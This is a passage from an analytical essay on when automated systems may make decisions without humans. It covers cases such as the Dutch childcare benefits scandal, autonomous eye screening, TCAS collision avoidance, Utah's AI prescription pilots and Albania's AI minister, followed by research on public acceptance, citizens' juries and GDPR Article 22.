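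From 2013, the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials saw that an application had a high score but not why, so they had a strong hint that something was wrong with the application and little reason to question the score.

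The authority also applied the benefits law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last €100 of its own share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand the full €12,000 back. A caseworker who considered that absurd had little power to reduce the sum, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019.

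Parents therefore had a human in the loop, an internal objection procedure and access to judges. None of these helped much while everyone involved applied the same harsh rule. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities and the courts had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law.

The software made the injustice worse by affecting who came under suspicion, but it did not set the size of the debts. Without the model, families would still have faced the same repayments, perhaps with less discrimination in who had to repay. Green's preference for public control of the system, rather than an official's involvement in each case, fits this history well, although voters and politicians had also demanded toughness on benefit fraud.

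### Eye screening in an ordinary clinic

Autonomous medical screening has a much better record. Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms, so people with the disease need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the system refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

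The main trial, which Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The researchers checked the system's results against expert readings of more detailed images of the same eyes. The system detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Both figures exceeded the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed with the regulator.

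If 1,000 people took the test and 100 of them had the disease, it would detect about 87 of those cases and miss 13. It would also send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. They would lose an afternoon, but the specialist would correct the mistake. The 13 people with missed cases would have no reason to question the result, as with any false negative, but most of them should have another chance to be diagnosed at their next annual test.

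A specialist might well miss fewer cases, but only among patients who attend the appointment. In a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered half the autonomous test during a clinic visit and referred the rest to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% in the second. At that second rate, a specialist who missed no cases would find only 22 of the 100 people with the disease.

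That comparison is rough because it combines two age groups. Much of the benefit also came from testing people on the spot. A clinic could do the same by sending the photographs to a human reader, but the reader would have to be available immediately to give patients an answer before they left, which is hard to arrange in a small clinic. The company accepts legal responsibility for the system's diagnoses, so patients harmed by the system can sue the company.

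### Benefits that arrive without an application

Governments can also automate the decision to give people money. Since 2015, Austria has paid its family allowance for most newborns without an application. When a hospital reports a birth, the civil register passes the details to the tax authority, whose system checks whether the family qualifies. If the family qualifies and the authority has the parents' bank details, the payments start.

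The system doesn't refuse a family when it lacks information. The authority writes to the parents to ask for it, and they can still make an ordinary application. New Zealand's plan to let software accept injury claims but never decline them is based on the same idea. But in Robodebt and MiDAS, missing information counted against the person.

Parents lose very little participation here, because few have anything to say about a form that asks for a date of birth the state already has. The public can still argue about how large the allowance should be and which families should get it. The remaining errors are mainly payments to people who don't qualify, and the authority has to look for these itself.

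### When pilots must follow the machine

The decisions described so far were frequent, and a government could at least repay the money after a mistake. A mistake in avoiding a collision between two aircraft is far more serious and cannot be undone, yet international rules require pilots to follow a machine over a human controller.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The air traffic controller, who was working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both planes descended. They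 collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made them explicit. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing the plane until the danger has passed.

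There are good reasons for giving the machine priority:

- **Time.** Pilots usually have less than 40 seconds from the instruction to the closest point, too little for a discussion.
- **Information.** TCAS measures the other plane's position about once a second. A controller's radar picture is several seconds older.
- **Coordination.** The two planes' systems exchange signals so that one goes up and the other down. This works only if both crews comply.

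The last reason rarely applies to the other decisions considered here. A benefits officer's override affects only the case at hand, but a pilot who overrides TCAS can make the other crew's correct response fatal. Even a pilot with good judgment therefore does better by being predictable.

Everyone on both planes also wants them to miss each other, whereas the people involved in a bail hearing want different things. Real encounters are rare, but engineers can test TCAS on millions of simulated ones. At Überlingen, TCAS failed to reverse its instructions when both planes began to descend. Engineers later changed the software to handle that situation better.

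The rule keeps a person at the controls, and pilots can refuse an instruction that would fly them into a mountain. But it removes their freedom to weigh the machine's instruction against the controller's. People chose the rule in advance and in public, after studying an accident, and they had far longer than 40 seconds to think.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether a machine can gradually take over from a doctor. A state program lets companies apply for temporary exemptions from rules that would block a new AI product. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, an AI service, would renew prescriptions under such an exemption. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

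Under the agreement, a doctor reviews each of the first 250 renewals before it goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone except when its rules refer a case to a clinician. It had not yet reached this last stage when Fortune (2026) reported that it was prescribing with "no doctor required". The state later tightened the rules by requiring 250 renewals within each group of medicines instead of 250 in total, and the system still needs the state's approval to move to the next stage. The AI can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and the list of medicines it can renew excludes controlled substances.

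About three months after the launch, a doctor or other licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, but had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the measurements of benefits for later.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose members had learned about the program from the news, recommended suspending it immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the Utah Department of Commerce issued the next day. An Associated Press report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), brought the dispute to a national audience in July, though it dates the letter to March. Doctors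 were still reviewing every renewal when the report appeared, and the company expected the reviews to end soon.

The board argued that a renewal is an opportunity to reassess the patient. A patient who keeps refilling a medicine without being reassessed might stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Comparing the AI's answer with a doctor's answer to the same questionnaire wouldn't reveal this problem, because neither examines the patient. In response, the state limits how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by video. That seems a reasonable compromise for a stable condition if the limit is low enough.

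Doctronic's early results are hard to interpret. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other and that the system was generally too cautious. If doctors often disagree with each other, 91% may be close to the highest agreement possible, but agreement with one doctor is then a weak test of whether a decision was correct.

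Legion Health, another company in the program, faces a stricter test, which Doctronic's early agreement rate would have failed. Legion renews some psychiatric medicines and must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

The service is also much smaller than the attention to it suggests. Nonalgorithmic cites figures Doctronic reported to the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if none of those completed requests led to serious harm, the 3/n bound allows a true rate of serious harm of about 1 in 200. That rate would be alarming for a service meant to handle a whole state's routine renewals, so the absence of incidents so far doesn't prove that the service is safe.

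### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots. They could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One, from Nolla Health, allows AI to diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone.

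Two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription in the pilot's opening stage, but not in the later ones, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. News reports gave conflicting impressions of the doctor's role. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* described AI as already prescribing, and Sunil's (2026) headline was *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The patient numbers and minimum lengths below come from the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

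| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No figure given | Monthly check of at least 10%, plus every reported side effect or escalated case | Ongoing |

The company announced the pilot on 5 October. Even if the first patient signed up that day and every stage went as fast as the rules allow, the third stage could not begin before 28 December. Each move to a new stage requires the state's written approval and at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. A pilot also cannot advance if the AI has missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription.

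The limits on what the AI may prescribe probably do as much for safety as the doctors do. It can treat only adults with milder acne, and only with creams and gels. It can't order isotretinoin, a far more powerful drug that can cause severe birth defects. A wrong cream may irritate a patient's skin for a few weeks, but the patient can stop using it. The state says explicitly that it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

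Patients can ask for a physician at any time without giving a reason or paying extra. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and companies must carry insurance or set money aside for claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. However, the physician who signs in the third stage will not have seen most of the cases, so the signature serves more to make someone accountable than to provide a second opinion.

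A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Few automated systems have such a clear procedure for restoring full human review. The procedure depends on Nolla keeping enough doctors available, which will be harder to justify commercially if they spend most of the year checking only one prescription in ten.

### Albania's minister and the AI arbitrator

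Some announcements make a machine sound more powerful than it is. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Until then, Diella had been an assistant on the government's website that helped people find services and obtain documents.

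A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a human politician still legally held the office's powers. Rama spoke of gradually moving decisions on tenders to Diella, and Reuters noted that the government gave no details of any human oversight. The appointment therefore showed that the government wanted to automate tender awards, but it did not establish that a machine had ever made one.

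Three months later, Albanian prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates a weakness in the plan. Officials who no longer choose the winning bidder might still take bribes to write criteria that favor one. Livermore's worry that a government could entrench itself through apparently neutral criteria also applies here.

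The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarizes each side's claims, lets the parties check the summaries, assesses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

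Despite the name, the machine proposes a decision and a person approves it. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry that arbitrators will accept poor drafts, particularly if the fee assumes a quick review. But the parties have more control than a benefit claimant does, because both must choose the process and a company that prefers a hearing can refuse. Letting them correct the summary also preserves part of a hearing's purpose, because they can check before the ruling whether the decider has understood their case.

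### Comparing the cases

| Case | Frequency | Complexity | Gravity | Reversibility | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Very high | Low with payslips, impossible without them | High | Money yes, distress no | Available, but each win cancelled one debt |
| MiDAS | High | Moderate, since fraud requires intent | High | Partial | Many people missed the deadline |
| Dutch childcare benefits | High | Moderate | High | Partial | Courts upheld the harsh rule for years |
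| Eye screening | High | Low | High if it misses disease | Often, if the next test finds it | A wrongly cleared patient has no reason to ask |
| Austrian family allowance | High | Low | Low | Easy | Ordinary application remains |
| Collision avoidance | Rare for any one pilot | Low | Extreme | None | Impossible |
| Utah renewals | Low so far | Low to moderate | Moderate | Usually | Physician on request |
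| Utah acne treatment | Low so far | Low | Low | Usually | Physician on request |
| AI arbitrator | Low so far | Moderate | Moderate | Partial | Courts can set awards aside on narrow grounds |
| Albanian procurement | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Partial | Unclear for an award by a machine |

The seriousness of the decision doesn't distinguish the good systems from the bad ones, because the most serious decision in the table also has the strongest case for obeying a machine. Access to appeal doesn't distinguish them either, since people could appeal in all three benefit scandals but can't during a near-collision.

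What a system does when it lacks information seems to matter more. Robodebt and MiDAS decided against people who hadn't replied. The eye-screening system refers patients whose photographs it can't read, Austria's tax authority writes to the parents, and Utah's pilots hand the case to a physician. An agency can require this kind of follow-up without knowing its system's error rate, but sending every doubtful case to a person costs money, which Robodebt was meant to save.

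Ten cases can only suggest such a pattern, and these ten are far from a random sample. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal are famous because they went wrong, while a system that processes tax refunds correctly for 20 years doesn't prompt a public inquiry. If 1,000 agencies automated a decision and five of them caused a scandal, newspapers would cover the five, and a reader might conclude that automation usually fails. The cases therefore don't show how often automated systems do harm.

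The successes come from a biased sample too. Companies publish trials that help them win approval, and Utah chose narrow, low-risk uses for its pilots. Good results with acne creams are weak evidence of how the same approach would work for chemotherapy.

The number of known failures depends on who is harmed. Complaints rarely reveal overpayments or missed illnesses, so a list of scandals will include many systems that took money from people and few that made those mistakes, regardless of how common each kind of failure is.

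Most of these cases also lack a fair comparison with people doing the same job. Michigan's two review figures nearly provide one, but officials may have received the harder or the easier files. To find out whether automation was to blame, a government would have to list all its decision systems, including routine ones, and record the error rate of each human process before replacing it. Michigan could then have compared MiDAS with the adjudicators it replaced, and might have stopped the system within weeks instead of two years.

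## What the public accepts: surveys, experiments and citizens' juries

People sometimes object to a decision made by an accurate automated system, and sometimes accept a human decision that is wrong. Psychologists have studied why people accept unfavorable decisions since the 1970s, long before machines made many of them.

### Being heard

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes. They found that people care about the procedure as well as the result, and prefer procedures that let them present their own case, even if somebody else decides it. The obvious explanation is that presenting a case gives them some influence over the outcome.

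In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer only because it can influence the decision. An experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some gave it only after hearing that the target was final, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

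The students who spoke too late couldn't prevent any mistakes, so their higher ratings suggest that people feel something like v, the value of participation apart from accuracy.

Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and courts. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate and to obey the law. Giving reasons for a decision also helps, especially with people the decision goes against, if the reasons seem sincere and specific.

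These studies show that hearings make people more accepting of decisions, but they don't establish whether that acceptance is justified. An agency that had already decided to stop somebody's benefit could hold a hearing, ignore everything the person said, and expect fewer complaints. Tyler found that speaking does little for people who think nobody considered their views, which gives some protection against sham hearings, but only when people can tell that the hearing is a sham.

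### Human and AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing before a machine also makes a decision seem fairer. In 2020 they asked 1,710 Americans to read a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old who loses his case. In one version he fails to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another a court denies him bail on a drug charge, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied three other details:

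- A human or an algorithm decided the case. The story described both as highly competent.
- John either had a hearing or didn't. In the algorithm's hearing, a computer transcribed what he said and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or was too complex to describe simply.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

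| Change in the average fairness rating | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing raised the fairness ratings of both human and AI judges, with no significant difference in the size of the increase. In the 2021 experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised ratings by about as much as replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered them. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but less fair than a human judge who also offered both.

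Comparing a machine with a human who neither listens nor gives reasons is fairly realistic. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge had usually decided before the hearing began. A machine that took account of what defendants said and gave reasons for its decisions might seem fairer.

The penalty for using an algorithm was 0.35 points in the camera case, 0.41 in the bail case and 0.56 in the manslaughter case. It may be larger for more serious decisions, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

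Chen and colleagues also estimated why the algorithm seemed less fair. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. A feeling that it understood John less well accounted for 12%, and a feeling that he had less of a voice for only 2%. These estimates assume that nothing the researchers failed to measure affected both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption they couldn't test. If the estimates are roughly right, people object to AI judges largely because they expect more mistakes, and better evidence of accuracy might reduce the objection. Asserting that the algorithm is accurate isn't enough, since participants who read the bail story were already told that it was.

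Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested a different remedy with 7,651 participants, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The judge's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to NJB's seminar notice on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding the judge closed the gap, even when the judge barely reviewed the case. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones, and rated decisions by AI alone as less fair.

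This suggests that the public would readily accept arrangements like the AI arbitrator, in which a person approves a machine's draft, but it is also a reason to worry about them. The experiments on automation bias showed that reviewers often miss a machine's errors, and a hurried reviewer will probably miss more. If the public can't tell a careful review from a token one, or doesn't mind the difference, an agency that wants only public acceptance will pay for the cheapest reviewer it can find. The 2026 paper calls this risk "human-washing", and it supports Green's objection that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt.

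The human judge closed the gap completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Perhaps people who already doubt that judges treat them fairly are less reassured by having one involved.

### Whether evidence of accuracy helps

People show algorithm aversion when they prefer a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm that generally does better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that researchers also use the term when nobody knows which is better, so the preference may not be a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe attribute algorithm aversion to causes including a desire for control, moral discomfort and a belief that human experts know things an algorithm doesn't. People also forgive a human's error more easily than a machine's.

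This last cause makes it harder to persuade people with evidence, because even an accurate system's full record includes mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before they chose between the model and a human. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

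In 2018 the same researchers found that many more people chose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that it hardly mattered how large an adjustment they could make. This resembles the finding that a brief human review reassures people as much as a thorough one. In both cases people respond to whether humans have some control and pay little attention to how much.

Aversion to algorithms also seems to grow with the seriousness of the decision. In *The Extent of Algorithm Aversion in Decision-Making Situations with Varying Gravity* (2023), Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues found that people rejected a more reliable algorithm more often when an error would have serious consequences. If only accuracy matters, this is the wrong way round, because they gave up the better option where mistakes do the most harm. Placing a higher value on participation could justify such a choice in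 a bail case, but it is a poor reason to want a less accurate reading of a brain scan, since the patient has little to tell whoever reads it.

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by contrast, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Public attitudes to algorithms therefore vary, so an agency can't measure them once and apply the result to every decision.

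### Replacing politicians

Judges apply rules made by others, so an AI judge doesn't affect the public's role in making those rules. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich studied how the EU sets its budget, a decision where AI could affect that role. In their online experiment, 572 people each judged one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding as they do now, an algorithm deciding alone, or politicians and an AI system deciding together.

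The researchers divided perceived legitimacy into input (whether citizens can influence the decision), throughput (whether the process is sound) and output (whether the results are good). Respondents gave the existing arrangement the highest rating for input. They rated politicians with AI about as highly as politicians without it for throughput and output, but tended to see decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate.

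Adding a human therefore repaired most of the damage, as it did in the experiments with judges. But respondents still saw politicians who shared the decision with AI as less democratic than those who didn't. That distinction is reasonable, since AI can improve a budget without giving voters more influence over it.

A 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain seems to point the other way. They asked people in several countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI. Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of Britons and over 75% of Chinese respondents. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents had ever used a system that could discuss politics. Giving an AI a few seats is also a much smaller step than letting it decide alone, and some respondents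 may have been expressing their opinion of politicians rather than of AI.

Answers also depend on the type of decision. In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), about 70% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, whereas about 60% thought it should play no role in deciding how to govern the country. Searching for fraud is frequent and has a fairly clear standard of correctness, while governing a country is far more complex. However, "a role" in finding fraud could mean anything from a tool that flags files for an investigator to a system like MiDAS, so the 70% may include people who would be appalled by the latter.

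### Why acceptance isn't legitimacy

All of these studies measure perceived legitimacy, which is different from the moral right to decide. A court can have that right without public support, as when it protects an unpopular defendant. Dutch voters wanted the government to be tough on benefit fraud, but that didn't justify its ruinous demands on parents.

Most respondents also have little at stake. People who read about John Smith online don't risk jail themselves, and most people who answer a question about benefit fraud will never be accused of it. An average can show strong approval even when the few people the system affects object to it. An overall figure, for example, would not have shown that Black liberals were less reassured.

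Public opinion still matters for practical reasons. If Tyler is right, people are less likely to obey a court they consider unfair, even if its rulings are excellent. When a decision involves a trade-off without a correct answer, such as how many false accusations to risk in order to catch one more fraud, the public's views are also among the reasons for choosing a rule. But people need to understand the trade-off before their answers mean much, and a short survey gives them little chance to do so.

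### Two British citizens' juries

A citizens' jury gives a small, representative group several days to question experts and discuss an issue before voting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two such juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organizers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and education. They also matched the jurors' initial opinions on automation to a national survey, so 23 of the 36 began uncomfortable with the idea of leaving more decisions to machines as their accuracy improved.

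The jurors chose between three automated systems:

- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and could give a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert but could explain almost nothing.

The jurors voted on four uses of AI. The first three were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, and screening job applications. The fourth, according to HeRC, the Manchester research center behind the juries, was deciding which offenders should be offered a rehabilitation program instead of the usual court procedure.

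| Votes out of 36 | System A | System B | System C | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The same people, given the same three options, reversed their preference when the decision changed, which is direct evidence that the balance people want between accuracy and participation depends on the decision. The kidney votes also show that people can value an explanation and still give it up for greater accuracy. Thirteen jurors thought it important for patients to get an explanation, but only three chose a less accurate system to provide one.

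The jurors' reasons suggest that the pattern reflects how complex each decision is. Seriousness can't explain it, since a stroke and a criminal charge can both ruin a life. Jurors saw an accurate diagnosis as the basis for all later treatment, and thought that transplant patients mainly needed to know they were getting a kidney. In recruitment, they doubted that there was one best person for a job, and without one, accuracy means little. In the criminal justice case, some doubted that any AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

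Jurors also asked what a person could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. Most thought a stroke patient had less use for one, although a few said it might help prevent another stroke. Jurors worried more about bias outside medicine, and many thought an explanation would help people find and challenge it. Others replied that recruiters and police officers are biased too, and that a machine might correct this.

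The medical votes were similar in both cities, but the recruitment vote is less reliable because 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B, while Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system, but not from any rejected applicant or defendant. This difference in witnesses may explain part of the difference between the medical and non-medical votes.

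None of the options had a human make the decision, so the votes don't show whether jurors would have preferred that. Getting reasons for a decision is also only one part of participating in the case. The juries assumed that more accurate systems provide less explanation, which van der Veer and colleagues point out isn't always true. When a simple model is just as accurate, there is no need to choose between accuracy and explanation.

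Larger but much shorter studies gave similar results. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the importance of explanations for 20 uses of AI, with parole reviews highest and organizing pictures lowest. Their answers were much the same whether the AI made the decision or only gave advice. Explanations mattered more to them when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce.

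When a more explainable AI was less accurate, however, people leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. They answered on a slider with a "completely accurate" AI at one end and a "not at all accurate" one at the other. Hardly anyone would want the second, however explainable it was, so the question favored accuracy. The questions in this part covered vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. None of these resembles a criminal case, so the result doesn't contradict the juries' vote on criminal justice.

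Some people want an official who can make exceptions as well as explain decisions. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for subjective or morally complex ones. They wanted what the researchers call "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. For example, a clerk might accept a late form from someone who had been in hospital, while a machine would still reject it, however well it explained the deadline.

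The drawback of negotiability is that it favors people who argue well or whom the clerk happens to like. The workshops also took place in 2019, when the AI systems most people had experienced couldn't hold a conversation. A current language model can take an excuse into account if its operator allows it. Newer studies would need to test whether people count that as negotiation.

### Letting the public set the rule

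The British juries helped shape official guidance on explaining AI decisions, but a regulator and a research institute wrote it. Other projects have turned people's preferences directly into a rule that a machine applies. The best known is *WeBuildAI* (2019), in which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food to organizations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which organization gets each donation, and an organization with greater need may be a longer drive away.

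Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff all took part. The method had four steps:

1. Each person compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the food.
2. A program used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities.
3. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients.
4. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher a model ranks it, and recommended those with the most points.

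The researchers reported that this made the allocation fairer and revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. Participants had a say in thousands of future deliveries without having to discuss each one. But the nonprofit's dispatchers still made the final choice. The case was also politically easy, because everyone involved wanted to feed people and only a few considerations mattered.

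Combining preferences is harder when groups disagree sharply. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers then proposed describing each person's preferences as a set of weights, for instance on passengers' lives or on youth, and having cars apply the average. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that averaging gives a minority less influence than its share of the population.

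The reason is easiest to see with a single consideration. Suppose 70% of people would spare the older of two pedestrians and 30% the younger, with weights of −1 and +1 on youth. The average is −0.4, which looks like a compromise. But the car only has to choose between two people, and −0.4 favors the older one every time, just as −1 would. With more considerations the minority wins some disputes, but fewer as the groups grow further apart. Feffer and colleagues' model implies these results for a minority of 30%:

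| Share of all choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 83% | 13% |

The figures depend on everyone answering honestly. If both groups exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority wins every dispute that reaches a stable result.

Averaging isn't the worst method, since a separate majority vote on each dispute would also leave this minority with nothing, but it looks more generous than it is. Letting one randomly chosen person's preferences settle each case would give the minority its full 30%, and nobody would gain by lying, but few people would want such decisions to depend on a lottery. The Borda count used for the food donations, like averaging, doesn't necessarily prevent strategic answers. Feffer and colleagues conclude that groups who disagree need to talk to each other as well as vote, which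 a citizens' jury allows them to do. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) used a citizens' jury in Brussels to discuss whether AI should distribute electricity during shortages.

Software can also make participation look more real than it is. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) presents a general framework that scores each possible action by how much each affected group would like the likely result, then looks for the best compromise. This makes conflicts between groups explicit, which predicting a single outcome does not. But the framework also accepts synthetic preferences in place of answers from real people. A bank might get a sensible lending rule from invented preferences without any borrower taking part.

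In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Anna Lenhart recommends that people subject to AI decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and bail help oversee the federal government's work when it buys such systems and writes technical standards for them. Her model is a program at the US Food and Drug Administration. After AIDS patients demanded a voice in drug development, the agency began to recruit and train patients to help oversee it. They advise on questions such as what a clinical trial should measure and which risks are worth taking.

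Such representatives would know things that a random sample of the public doesn't, such as how often a benefits office loses documents. They could also ask about error trade-offs before the agency signs a contract, while the trade-offs are still easy to change. Lenhart acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which an organization consults people for show and gives them no influence over the result. Training and paying the representatives wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If the agency can ignore their advice without giving reasons, the representatives have reached only the second of the six levels that Ovadya and colleagues describe.

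## How laws decide where a human is required

Laws also show how societies have balanced machine accuracy against human participation, and unlike survey answers, they are binding. Most require a human when a decision has serious effects, when officials have discretion, or when the decision is a judge's to make. A few also base the requirement on how many people a system affects. Hardly any base it on whether the machine or the official is more accurate.

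### Decisions with serious effects

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

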